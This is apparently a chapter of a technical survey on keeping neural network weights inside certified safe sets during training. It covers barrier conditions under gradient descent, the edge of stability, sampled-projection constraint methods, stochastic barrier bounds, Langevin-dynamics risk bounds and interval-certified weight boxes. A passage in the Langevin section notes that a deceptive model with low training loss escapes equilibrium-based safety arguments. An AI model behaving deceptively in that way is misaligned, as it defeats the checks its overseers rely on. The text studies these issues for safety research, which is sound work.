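Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and this determined whether a run would stay in the disc with R² = 5. Gradient descent doesn't conserve it. Write r = ab − 2, so that one step gives

a(new) = a − ηrb
b(new) = b − ηra

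When we square both lines and subtract, the terms in η cancel and the terms in η² remain:

a²(new) − b²(new) = (1 − η²(ab − 2)²)(a² − b²)

Each step therefore shrinks the difference between a² and b², as long as η|ab − 2| is below √2. From (2, 0.5) with η = 0.1, a² − b² falls from 3.75 to about 3.70 over the whole run. The run ends at a² + b² ≈ 5.45, close to the 5.48 of gradient flow, and it still leaves the disc, as predicted earlier.

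At η = 0.4 the prediction fails:

| Step | ab | a² − b² | a² + b² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.78 | 3.37 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 2.29 | 5.56 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 3.66 | 0.143 |
| limit | 2.00 | 1.99 | 4.47 | 0 |

The weights now leave the disc immediately, return, leave again and finally settle inside it, whereas gradient flow would have ended outside. The loss also rises on two of the first four steps, which can't happen under gradient flow.

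### The descent lemma

The descent lemma gives a condition under which the loss cannot rise. If the curvature of the loss along the step is at most S, then

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L‖²

The right-hand side is below L(θ) whenever η < 2/S and the gradient isn't zero. This is the same correction as before, applied to h = c − L. The gradient term lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖², and the curvature term can raise it by up to (η²S/2)‖∇L‖².

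The lemma also bounds the drift. If η ≤ 1/S throughout the run, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². In the two-weight network, a step changes a² − b² by at most η²‖∇L‖², so the total change over the run is at most 2ηL(0). For the run with η = 0.1, this bound is 0.1, about twice the actual change.

At a solution of the two-weight problem, the largest curvature is a² + b². Gradient flow from (2, 0.5) would end at a solution with curvature 5.48, but for η = 0.4 the threshold 2/η is 5. Gradient descent can't converge to such a solution, because near it each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.4 × 5.48 ≈ −1.19. Instead, ab keeps swinging past 2, and each swing shrinks a² − b², which lowers the curvature at the nearest solutions. The swings die out once this curvature is below 5.

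### The edge of stability

Something similar happens in larger networks, including the Vision Transformer described earlier, because gradient flow tends to increase the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss). In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness of networks trained with gradient descent on the full data set. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. About 215 steps after its sharpness reached the threshold of 2/η = 200, oscillations along the direction of greatest curvature made the loss spike. Training didn't diverge, however, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. The loss rose on many individual steps but kept falling over long periods.

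The same pattern appeared in eleven network designs with two different losses, and in a transformer trained on text. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size partway through a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold. The standard form of momentum changes the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there.

Training with steps small enough to avoid this is possible but very slow. When a VGG image classifier was trained by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training with η = 0.16 took 329 steps.

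Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarize an explanation that Damian and colleagues published in 2023. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a first approximation,

x(new) = −(1 + ηy)x
y(new) = y + η(p − qx²/2)

where p is the rate at which training increases the sharpness and q measures how strongly oscillations reduce it. While y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows. When x² exceeds 2p/q, the sharpness begins to fall, and once y is negative the oscillation shrinks again. Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a trajectory confined to weights with sharpness of at most 2/η.

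The real weights repeatedly cross the threshold, as in the Vision Transformer run, so this isn't an invariance guarantee, although it resembles a safe set that training enforces by itself. The proof also covers only a limited number of steps and assumes that a single direction is near the threshold, but Cohen and colleagues found that the next few largest curvatures also rise to about 2/η.

The threshold itself is less reliable than the early experiments suggested. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimizers, always using the full data set, and divided the measured sharpness by the predicted threshold. For Adam and AdamW the typical ratio was just below 1. For plain gradient descent it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the step size increased, and for AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, it reached 21.07. Lee and Lee attribute the deviations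 to the direction of the update, which need not be the direction of greatest curvature. For an update −ηu, they write the change in the loss exactly as

ΔL = −η(A − B)

where A = ∇L·u and B is η/2 times an average of the curvature along the step, weighted by ‖u‖². If A is positive, the loss rises precisely when B/A exceeds 1. In the second step of the table above, B/A is 1.09. Across the optimizers, the median of this ratio stayed near or below 1. However, calculating B requires the loss after the step, so the formula explains a rise but doesn't predict it.

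For Adam, the relevant curvature is the one measured after rescaling each weight by Adam's step size for it. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for this rescaled curvature as 38/η at the standard settings. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising meanwhile, so a limit on the rescaled curvature doesn't limit K or S in the bounds above. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies step by step how Adam's rescaling regulates the curvature near the threshold.

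When training uses random mini-batches, the sharpness settles below 2/η, and the gap widens as the batches get smaller. Liao and colleagues derive a gap of ηqσ²/(4p), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the formula. Batch sharpness, the expected curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient, does settle at 2/η.

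### What remains of the sublevel-set certificate

The run in the table starts in the set L ≤ ½, which is invariant under gradient flow, and leaves it at the second step. The descent lemma restores the certificate if η < 2/S, where S bounds the curvature throughout the set. If the sublevel set is unbounded, such a bound usually also requires a limit on the norm of the weights, and the resulting step sizes may be as impractical as those for the VGG network.

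One can instead choose c well above the current loss and apply the discrete barrier condition to h = c − L. The loss may then rise, as long as no single step closes more than a fraction γ of the remaining gap between L and c. With c = 1, the rise from 0.370 to 0.549 closes 28 per cent of the gap, so γ = 0.3 permits it. The program has to calculate the loss after each step and reject steps that violate the condition. If c bounds the loss on the full data set, the program must process all the data for every attempted step.

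Forcing the loss to fall at every step, as Wang and Fazlyab's search does, is more restrictive. Cohen and colleagues set η at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall. Training was much slower than with η fixed at its initial value, even though the fixed η often increased the loss.

### Projecting updates onto a sampled safe region

The method closest to a discrete barrier for neural network weights is SCPO, which Cao and Borrelli (2025) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*. It trains a network under constraints h(θ) ≥ 0 whose formula and gradient may be unknown. It only requires measurements of h for given weights, which can be made, for example, by simulating a controller and recording how close it comes to a limit.

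At each step the program keeps a small bank of candidate updates d₁, …, dₘ. The latest candidate is the ordinary gradient step, and the others lead to recent weights whose safety the program has already measured. The new update must be a weighted sum of the candidates, s = c₁d₁ + … + cₘdₘ. The program chooses the numbers cᵢ that bring s as close as possible to the gradient step while satisfying

h + Σcᵢ(hᵢ − h) − (K/2)(‖s‖² + Σ|cᵢ|‖dᵢ‖²) ≥ 0

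Here h is the value at the current weights, hᵢ is the value measured after candidate i, and K is a Lipschitz constant for ∇h. The first sum uses measured differences to estimate the effect of the update. The last bracket accounts for curvature twice, once for the update itself and once for the error in using differences instead of gradients.

The permitted cᵢ form a convex set, so standard software can find the best ones. There is one unknown per candidate rather than one per weight, although the program still has to store the bank.

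The safety proof is an induction. If the current weights are safe, c = 0 satisfies the condition, so the program always has a solution. Any solution gives safe weights, so the same argument applies at the next step. Cao and Borrelli also prove that a non-zero update points in a direction that lowers the loss. If the full update is too long to lower the loss, the program can shorten it without breaking the condition, because the permitted set is convex and contains zero.

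In the two-weight example, take the step (0.25, 0.25) from (1, 1) as the only candidate. Then h = 1, h₁ = −0.125 and K = 2, and the condition becomes

1 − 1.25c − 0.125c² ≥ 0

The largest solution is c ≈ 0.74. The weights move to about (1.19, 1.19), where h = 0.19. The exact condition would have allowed c ≈ 0.90, so accounting for curvature twice shortens the step by about a sixth.

Cao and Borrelli add the output of a neural network to that of a simple backup controller already known to be safe. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the combined controller starts out safe. For linear systems, they also choose a constraint that implies stability. Let V(x) be the total future cost of running the backup controller from state x. The constraint requires that, from every relevant state, taking one action with the new controller and then switching to the backup has a total cost of at most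 V(x) plus an allowance. If the allowance is smaller than the cost of the current step, V falls at each step and the system approaches its target.

In the first experiment, a regression task, the network had to fit sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x for x from −3 to 3 while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although the target exceeds these limits in places. The network started as the zero function and learned from 64 new samples per epoch, and the program checked the limits at 64 evenly spaced points. The trained network followed the target within the limits and levelled off where the target exceeded them, with no violations at the checked points. A version trained with a penalty in the loss instead of the projection violated the limits.

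In the second experiment, the controller moved a point mass along a line. The position and velocity had to stay between −15 and 15, and the control input was clipped to between −1 and 1. The network learned by imitating a malicious expert, an aggressive controller that had noise added and failed to stabilize the system from some states. The program enforced the stability constraint on a 50 × 50 grid of states. In an example run after 16 epochs, the trained controller came close to the expert's path while staying within the limits. In a test on sampled states after training, it stabilized the system from every state where the backup controller did, while the expert failed from some of those states.

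The experiment doesn't quite meet the stability theorem's assumptions if its cost is ‖x‖² + u², which Cao and Borrelli used to design the backup controller. The allowance was ‖x‖², so V only has to fall by u² per step and need not fall at all when the input u is zero.

### Where the induction can fail

The induction is valid only if K is at least as large as the true constant, which is unknown in practice. SCPO starts with the largest slope between sampled points, which Cao and Borrelli acknowledge is an optimistic estimate. It raises K exponentially whenever a measurement contradicts that estimate, but a slope can be small even where the curvature is large.

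For example, take one weight x and the constraint h = e^(−5x) − 0.1, which holds up to x = 0.46. At x = 0, h is 0.9, and a candidate step of length 1 gives −0.093, so the slope between the two points is about 0.99. With this estimate as K, the condition permits a move to x = 0.52, where h = −0.024 and the constraint no longer holds. The true constant between the two points is 25, and with that value the program would move only to x = 0.06, which makes progress very slow.

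A measurement at x = 0.52 would reveal the error, and a larger K would then shorten the step. If the program takes this measurement before accepting the weights, it can establish their safety without relying on K, but a later measurement would come when the unsafe weights are already in use. SCPO also measures the safety of the uncorrected gradient step at every iteration. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a real machine it would require running a controller that may be unsafe.

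Even a correct K protects only the situations chosen for measurement. In the regression, the checked points are 0.095 apart. If the network's output curves as sharply as the target can, it could exceed the limit by up to 0.07 between two points that both pass. In the control task, neighbouring grid states differ by about 0.6 in position or velocity, and the proof doesn't cover the states between them. Cao and Borrelli note that neural network verification tools could in principle check the whole region for small networks, but don't yet scale to deep ones.

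## Random gradients

Computing the loss gradient over a large data set takes a long time, so most training programs estimate it. At each step they draw a random mini-batch of examples and use the average gradient over that batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The estimates equal the full gradient on average, but each one differs from it by a random error called gradient noise.

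Suppose the two-weight network trains on two examples, both with input x = 1, with targets 1 and 3. The average loss is ½(ab − 2)² plus a constant, so gradient flow is the same as before and never takes ab from below 2 to above 2. With one example per step, however, the gradient is (ab − 2 ± 1)(b, a). At ab = 2, a step on the second example raises the product, so the set ab ≤ 2 is no longer invariant, and whether a run leaves it depends on which examples are drawn.

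The earlier guarantees for Lion's box and the discretized form of robust safe gradient flow do not require a correct loss gradient, so they still hold with certainty under random batches if the program draws the batch before correcting the step and can evaluate h exactly. Guarantees become probabilistic when the step is not corrected, when noise is added after the correction, or when h itself is estimated from data, which is a separate problem.

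### Noise with and without a limit

A margin can cover noise of limited size. If the noise moves the weights by at most ε per step, the weights stay in the safe set as long as the noise-free part of each step ends at least ε inside it. In the two-example data set, the noise in one step has length η√(a² + b²), which is at most 0.017 in the disc a² + b² ≤ 3 when η = 0.01. Every step is therefore safe if its noise-free part ends in a disc of radius 1.715 instead of 1.732. This lowers the largest usable target for the product ab from 1.5 to 1.47.

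A single mislabelled example with a huge gradient can determine the margin for the whole run, because the margin has to cover the worst possible batch. Gradient clipping, a common practice, shortens any gradient above a set length. This limits the length of each step without requiring knowledge of the data.

No margin covers Gaussian noise, which can take any value. Suppose each step adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight, after any correction, and the safe set lies in a ball of radius R. Consider just one weight. If its value before the noise is positive, noise above R carries it out of the ball, and if it is negative, noise below −R does. Every step therefore has a chance of leaving of at least

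p = P(Z > R/s)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The chance of staying for N steps is at most (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero, so the run eventually leaves with probability one. No correction made before the noise can prevent this, but a projection afterwards, which moves the weights to the closest safe point, can.

The run may take a very long time to leave. For the disc with R² = 3 and s = 0.5, p is about 0.00027 and the run leaves within 4,000 steps on average. With s = 0.1, p is about 10⁻⁶⁷. The run usually leaves much sooner than one would estimate from this p, because noise accumulates over many steps, but the exit may still come long after training has ended.

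### The barrier inequality under noise

The continuous-time version of noisy training is a stochastic differential equation,

dθ = v dt + σ dW

where W is Brownian motion, a random path whose movement over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. By Itô's formula, the expected rate of change of h is then ∇h·v plus ½σ² times the sum of the second derivatives of h in each weight. For the two-weight disc, the extra term is −2σ².

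*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) used this expected rate in the barrier inequality and concluded that the safe set is invariant with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gave a counterexample using Brownian motion on a line, with h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the inequality holds even though Brownian motion does not stay positive.

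So and colleagues also worked out how strong the inward push must be. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h and s² its variance per unit of time, and suppose that μ/s² = γh^(−p) for some γ > 0. If p < 1 and the noise does not fade, the run reaches the boundary with positive probability. If p > 1, or if p = 1 and γ ≥ ½, the run never reaches it. When the noise has constant size, the push must therefore grow without limit near the boundary, and growth slower than 1/h is not enough. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also finds that the inputs become unbounded there, and proposes high-order barriers to reduce them. In training with finite Gaussian steps, even an unlimited push fails if the noise is added after it.

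The faulty claim has outlived its refutation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FESSNC*, again state that the inequality gives safety with probability one. An illustrative counterexample is

dx = −(x/2)dt + x dW, with h = 1 − x²

The expected rate of change of h is zero, so the condition holds, but a run that starts at x = 0.5 reaches the boundary x = 1 with probability ¼. This is because the expected value of x² stays at ¼, while every run either reaches the boundary, where x² = 1, or approaches zero.

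### Bounding the chance of leaving

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let B be a function of the weights with three properties:

- B ≥ 0 everywhere.
- B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set.
- From any safe θ, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(θ) + c.

Imagine stopping the run as soon as it enters the unsafe set. The expected value of B after N steps is then at most B(θ₀) + cN. Runs that have entered contribute at least 1 each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Hence

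P(unsafe at some step up to N) ≤ B(θ₀) + cN

With B(θ₀) = 0.01 and c = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.02 for 10,000 steps. For a million steps it is 1.01, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

A network with one weight, f(x) = wx, produces exactly these numbers. Let each step use a fresh example with x = 1 or −1 and a label of 2x plus a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. Writing e = w − 2, one step of SGD gives

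e(new) = (1 − η)e + ηn

where n is standard normal. Call the weights unsafe when |e| ≥ 1, and take B = e². The expected rise is at most η², which is 10⁻⁶ for η = 0.001, and a start at w = 1.9 has B = 0.01.

The bound is weak for long runs because it doesn't account for the pull back towards e = 0. With B = exp(500(e² − 1)), the same calculation puts the chance of leaving the safe set within a million steps below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The run is still certain to leave eventually, because the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded.

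*Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Steinhardt and Tedrake) uses convex optimization to search for exponential barriers of this type. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) derives finite-time bounds in continuous and discrete time. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a similar function to prove a lower bound on the probability that a run leaves the safe set, which can show that a certificate is impossible.

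If c = 0, B is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The bound then no longer depends on N, and the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most B(θ₀). This result is Ville's inequality. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) reports that the first stochastic barrier certificates already used it. In the counterexample above, B = x² gives the exact answer, ¼. But if the safe set is bounded and the Gaussian noise is persistent, the run is certain to leave, so no such B can have B(θ₀) < 1. A bound below 1 therefore requires the noise to fade somewhere inside the set.

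One can also require the discrete barrier condition only on average, so that the expected value of h after a step is at least (1 − γ)h. If h never exceeds h_max, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least (1 − γ)^N h(θ₀)/h_max. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses Ville's inequality to derive bounds of this kind. These bounds can be very weak. In the disc with R² = 3, a run from (1, 1) has h = 1 and h_max = 3, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at most 1/3, even for a single step.

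The hard part is finding B. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for networks that predict the next state of a physical system. The method divides the safe set into regions, bounds the network between two linear functions in each region, and searches for a polynomial B. It can handle networks with several layers of hundreds of neurons each, but their weights are fixed and the state is that of the physical system. To apply the method to training, the state would have to be the weights, and the third condition would have to hold at every safe point of a space with perhaps a million dimensions.

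### Unsafe sets under Langevin dynamics

Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, avoids searching for B by assuming a simpler loss. The motivation is a safety argument by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI system that only makes predictions. It requires the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor to be small at every time t. The model of training is

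dθ = −∇L dt + σ dW

known as Langevin dynamics, with noise of the same size in every direction. Oberman makes these assumptions:

- The curvature of the loss is between m and K in every direction at every point, with m > 0. The loss is therefore smooth and strongly convex, with a single minimum, where L = 0.
- Every unsafe θ has a loss of at least G, the energy gap.

In the long run the weights settle into an equilibrium distribution with density proportional to e^(−2L/σ²). Let P∞ be the chance that weights drawn from it are unsafe. With d weights and small noise,

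P∞ ≤ exp(−(m/σ²)(r − σ√(d/(2m)))²), where r = √(2G/K)

Unsafe weights are at least r away from the minimum, and with noise, the weights typically stay within about σ√(d/(2m)) of it. The bound is useful only if r is larger than this second distance, which requires G > dKσ²/(4m). For a million weights with m = 1, K = 100 and σ² = 10⁻⁶, G must exceed 25, while a ten-class classifier that guesses evenly has a loss of only 2.3.

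For large noise there is a different bound,

P∞ ≤ C(K/(πσ²))^(d/2)

which shrinks exponentially with d if σ² > K/π and C stays fixed. Both conditions are problematic. With K = 100, σ² would have to exceed 32, and a quadratic loss over a million weights would then average about 8 million at equilibrium. C depends on the volume of the unsafe set, and Oberman cautions that it may grow with d. The paper nevertheless counts sets defined by a few weights among those with a fixed C, which is a mistake. For L = ½‖θ‖² and σ² = 2, the chance that the first weight exceeds 1 is 16 per cent, whatever the number of other weights.

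During training, before equilibrium, the bound is

P(θ(t) unsafe) ≤ P∞ + √(χ²P∞) e^(−mt)

where χ² measures how much the starting distribution differs from the equilibrium one. The proof shows that this difference shrinks at rate m and then converts it into a statement about one set with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Once t exceeds (1/(2m)) log(χ²/P∞), the chance is at most 2P∞. This waiting time typically grows in proportion to d. Suppose a million weights start with half their equilibrium spread, with m = 1 and P∞ = 10⁻⁹. The wait is then about 207,000 units of training time, or 20 million steps at η = 0.01.

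Oberman shows with an example that some waiting is unavoidable. A single weight with loss θ²/2 and σ² = 2 starts at θ = 10, and the unsafe set is the interval from 4 to 6. The probability that the weight is in this interval is zero at the start and about 0.00003 at equilibrium. At t = ln 2, however, the weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 5 and variance ¾, so the probability is 0.75, about 24,000 times the equilibrium value. The interval lies between the start and the minimum, so the weight can be likely to be in it during training even though its equilibrium probability is small.

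A second bound limits this swelling. If the starting density is at most M times the equilibrium density everywhere, the chance of being unsafe never exceeds M·P∞. M is infinite if training starts at a single point, and 2^1,000,000 if a million weights start with half their equilibrium spread. Oberman also proves faster relaxation for some shapes of unsafe set, such as a small ball far from the minimum, where the rate is effectively 2m for a long time.

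All these bounds apply to the chance of being in the unsafe set at one given time. The chance of ever entering it can be much larger. In the example, the weight moves continuously from 10 to near zero, so it is certain to pass through the interval, although its chance of being there at any given time never gets much above 0.75. If people use only the final weights, the chance at the final time is what matters. If the model acts during training, or if someone may use an intermediate checkpoint, the chance of ever entering matters, and the bound with B covers it. For N discrete steps, the sum of the chances at each step is also a valid bound. With a chance of at most 10⁻⁹ per step, the total for 10,000 steps is at most 10⁻⁵. This sum cannot be used in continuous time, which has infinitely many moments.

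### Where feedforward networks differ

The two-weight loss is not strongly convex, and it has no equilibrium distribution because the integral of e^(−2L/σ²) over all a and b is infinite. The integral diverges because the low-loss region extends forever along the axes. Weight decay makes the integral finite but leaves two separate minima. With a decay rate of 0.1, the minima are at a = b = ±1.38, where the penalized loss is 0.195. Any path between them passes through a point where the penalized loss is at least 2. The typical crossing time therefore grows like e^(2 × 1.805/σ²), which is about 5 × 10¹⁵ for σ² = 0.1.

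Oberman notes that the trajectory bound also holds without convexity if m is replaced by the rate at which the distribution relaxes. That rate can be tiny. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) approximates it from the highest energy barrier when noise is low. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) proves that for many non-convex losses the rate falls rapidly to zero as the learning rate does, but stays constant for strongly convex ones. The two minima above compute the same function, so crossing slowly between them does no harm. In a large network, though, different minima can compute different functions, so a bound that applies only after 10¹⁵ units of time is useless.

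Oberman therefore presents the convex model as a description of fine-tuning or late training near one minimum. The energy gap is a separate assumption, and it fails in the most worrying cases. A deceptive model that performs well on the training data has a low loss, so no argument based on the equilibrium distribution can rule it out. The safety argument relies on a guardrail that filters outputs to handle such models.

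Two results for deep networks do not require global convexity, but both are local. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) bounds the expected loss while the weights stay in a certain region. An and Lu, in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, prove that the whole SGD run stays in such a region with positive probability, a much weaker guarantee than staying there with probability near one.

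Real gradient noise also differs from the Gaussian model. A finite data set has finitely many possible batches, so the noise is bounded at any given θ. If there are more weights than examples, the noise is also confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. With 5,000 examples and a million weights, it spans at most 4,999 dimensions. The argument that a run with Gaussian noise must eventually leave the set therefore does not automatically carry over.

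In some places the noise vanishes. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes sets of weights that SGD never leaves, whatever the batches and the learning rate. If a hidden neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, they stay zero, provided that the activation function is zero at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they stay identical. In the two-weight network, the only hidden neuron has zero weights at the origin, so SGD never leaves the origin. SGD also never leaves the line a = b, because swapping a and b does not change the output, so equal weights receive equal updates. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each has 3,000 sets in which one neuron's weights and bias are all zero, and about 1.5 million in which two neurons are identical.

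These sets have no volume, so a random start almost never lies in one, but noise can draw a run towards them. Chen and colleagues prove this in one dimension for a smooth loss whose noise fades in proportion to the distance from the set. The two-weight network illustrates the effect when a = b = w and the targets are −8 and 12, which still average 2. Near zero, a step with η = 0.05 multiplies w by 0.6 or 1.6. The average factor is 1.1, so the expected weight grows, but one step of each kind multiplies w by 0.96. Almost every run that starts close enough to zero therefore collapses to zero, where the average loss is higher than at ab = 2. A supermartingale does exist here, because the expected value of B = |w|^0.1 falls at every step while |w| < 1, so a run from w = 10⁻¹⁰ has at most a 10 per cent chance of reaching |w| = 1.

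The collapse can be a safety guarantee or a training failure, depending on the specification. A model with constant Gaussian noise does not reproduce the collapse at all. Chen and colleagues found neurons that had vanished or become identical in trained deep networks as well.

### Building constraints into noisy training

For simple sets, the most reliable method is to project the weights back onto the set after adding the noise. In the disc, projection multiplies (a, b) by √3/√(a² + b²) whenever the weights land outside. The result is safe however large the noise was. For a constraint on a network's outputs, projection is usually too hard because it requires finding the closest safe weights.

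Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues (2021), in *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics*, build the limits into the state and apply the method to neural networks. To keep a weight θᵢ between −r and r, they add a variable ξᵢ and require

θᵢ² + ξᵢ² = r²

The pair then moves on a circle, and a force perpendicular to the circle cancels any part of the gradient or noise that would push the pair off it. In continuous time, the limit holds for every run. With finite steps, the program has to put the pair back on the circle after each step. Other versions limit the total size of a neuron's incoming weights or keep a weight matrix orthogonal.

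Extra variables like these can create false resting points, as happened earlier with h = y². At θᵢ = r and ξᵢ = 0, the circle's tangent points in the ξ direction, so the loss gradient has no effect even if it points inward. Noise moves the pair off this point, and the gradient can then have an effect again.

In the main illustration, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two interleaved spirals. Constrained training with added noise reached 91.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for plain SGD, and weight decay did not improve on SGD. Over 100 runs, the average curvature of the boundary between the classes was 519 for SGD, 51 with weight decay and 6 with the constraints and noise. These results support using the constraints to improve accuracy on new data, but the experiment did not test a safety specification.

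Zilberstein, Segarra and Chamon (2025), in *Sampling with Shielded Langevin Monte Carlo Using Navigation Potentials*, sample from a space with convex holes that the state must avoid. Earlier constrained samplers use projections, barriers or penalties, and most require a convex safe set. The shielded method uses a function β(x) that is positive outside the holes and zero on their edges. It adds a force that pushes the state away from the holes and multiplies the noise by β, so the noise fades near an edge. They note that constant noise could still knock the state into a hole.

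The criterion of So and colleagues explains why this works in continuous time. Near an edge, the push stays roughly constant while the noise variance shrinks like β², so their ratio grows like 1/β². This is the p = 2 case, in which the state never reaches the edge. With finite steps, a large enough Gaussian draw can still move the state into a hole.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional distribution with two round obstacles and on decoding radio signals, not on network training. In the first test, samples were driven away from the likely regions when the repulsion was too strong and got stuck on the edges of the obstacles when it was too weak. For weights, a program could also check each proposed step and discard any that lands in a hole. This would restore certainty but require evaluating the constraint at every step.

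## Certified regions of weight space

When a constraint on a network's outputs makes projection onto the safe set too hard, one can find a simpler region inside that set, prove that every network in it meets the specification, and project onto that region instead. The proof doesn't require a model of training, because the program corrects or rejects any update that would move the weights outside the region, whatever optimizer, batch or data set produced it.

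### Locally invariant domains

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) calls a certified region of weight space a locally invariant domain. Let φ(θ; x, y) measure how badly the network with weights θ does on an example (x, y). In the paper's experiments, the specification is a minimum accuracy, so φ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A connected set T that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if the expected value of φ is at most δ for every θ in T.

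"Invariant" here means that the specification holds throughout T. The definition doesn't involve dynamics, so T is forward invariant only because the program enforces it. If the current weights meet the specification, they form a valid domain on their own, but training within that domain can't change them. The aim is therefore to find a large domain.

Suppose the output of the two-weight network must never exceed 1.5 times the input in size, and the current weights are a = b = 1. Then every box

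|a| ≤ A, |b| ≤ 1.5/A

with A between 1 and 1.5 is a locally invariant domain. Projection onto a box just clips each weight to its interval. With A = √1.5 ≈ 1.22, training towards ab = 2 ends at the corner where ab = 1.5. All these boxes have an area of 6, but if A = 1.5, b has no room to grow. The size of a region therefore doesn't settle how useful it is. The disc a² + b² ≤ 3 is also a certified region and contains the box with A = √1.5, but in large networks boxes are much easier to check.

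### Interval bounds over weights

To certify a box, one needs the worst output of any network in it. Interval bound propagation calculates a bound layer by layer. If a weight lies within r of w, and its input lies within s of z, their product lies within

|w|s + r|z| + rs

of wz. Adding these intervals over a neuron's inputs gives an interval for the neuron, and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, maps the two ends of that interval to the new ends. For a classifier, the last step compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible scores of the others. If the right class still wins, every network in the box classifies the example correctly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues put the cost at no more than four times that of an ordinary pass through the network.

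The bounds are always valid but can be loose, because interval arithmetic treats related quantities as independent. If an activation lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the next layer subtracts it from itself, the true result is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Depth shrinks the box even when the bounds are exact. Suppose each layer in a chain has one weight, equal to 1, and the product of the weights must not exceed 1.21. Each weight can then grow by 0.1 in a two-layer chain, since 1.1² = 1.21, but by only about 0.019 in a ten-layer chain. Width has a similar effect, because the box must be small enough for the worst combination of weight changes. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight can change by 0.01, the neuron's value can change by 10, although changes of that size with random signs would typically alter it by only about 0.3.

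Uncertainty in an early layer also grows as it passes through all the later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the search for a large box to give wide intervals to the last layers and narrow ones to the first, which in a deep enough network leaves the early layers practically frozen.

### InterContiNet

The method began as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability at an old task while learning a new one. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm called InterContiNet, which gives each weight a centre and a radius. It trains the centres in the usual way, then sets the radii as large as allowed and shrinks them by gradient descent on the worst-case loss until the resulting box of weight values guarantees a chosen fraction of the accuracy the network has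 just reached. On the next task, each centre must stay in its old interval and the new box must lie inside the old one, so the guarantee for the first task remains valid during all later ones.

In a run on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on its first task. A fraction of 95 per cent guaranteed that this accuracy would never fall below 90.5 per cent. With a fraction of 5 per cent the guarantee was almost useless, but first-task accuracy still stayed above 90 per cent throughout. The worst network in a box can therefore be much less accurate than the one that training finds.

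The table gives the average percentage accuracy after five tasks of two classes each. Learning without Forgetting is an established method that discourages changes in the network's outputs but offers no guarantee. In the easiest setting, each image is labelled with the task it comes from.

| Data and setting | Plain gradient descent | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet | All tasks at once |
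|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 96.3 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, same two outputs for every task | 64.6 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, ten separate classes | 19.0 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 64.7 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
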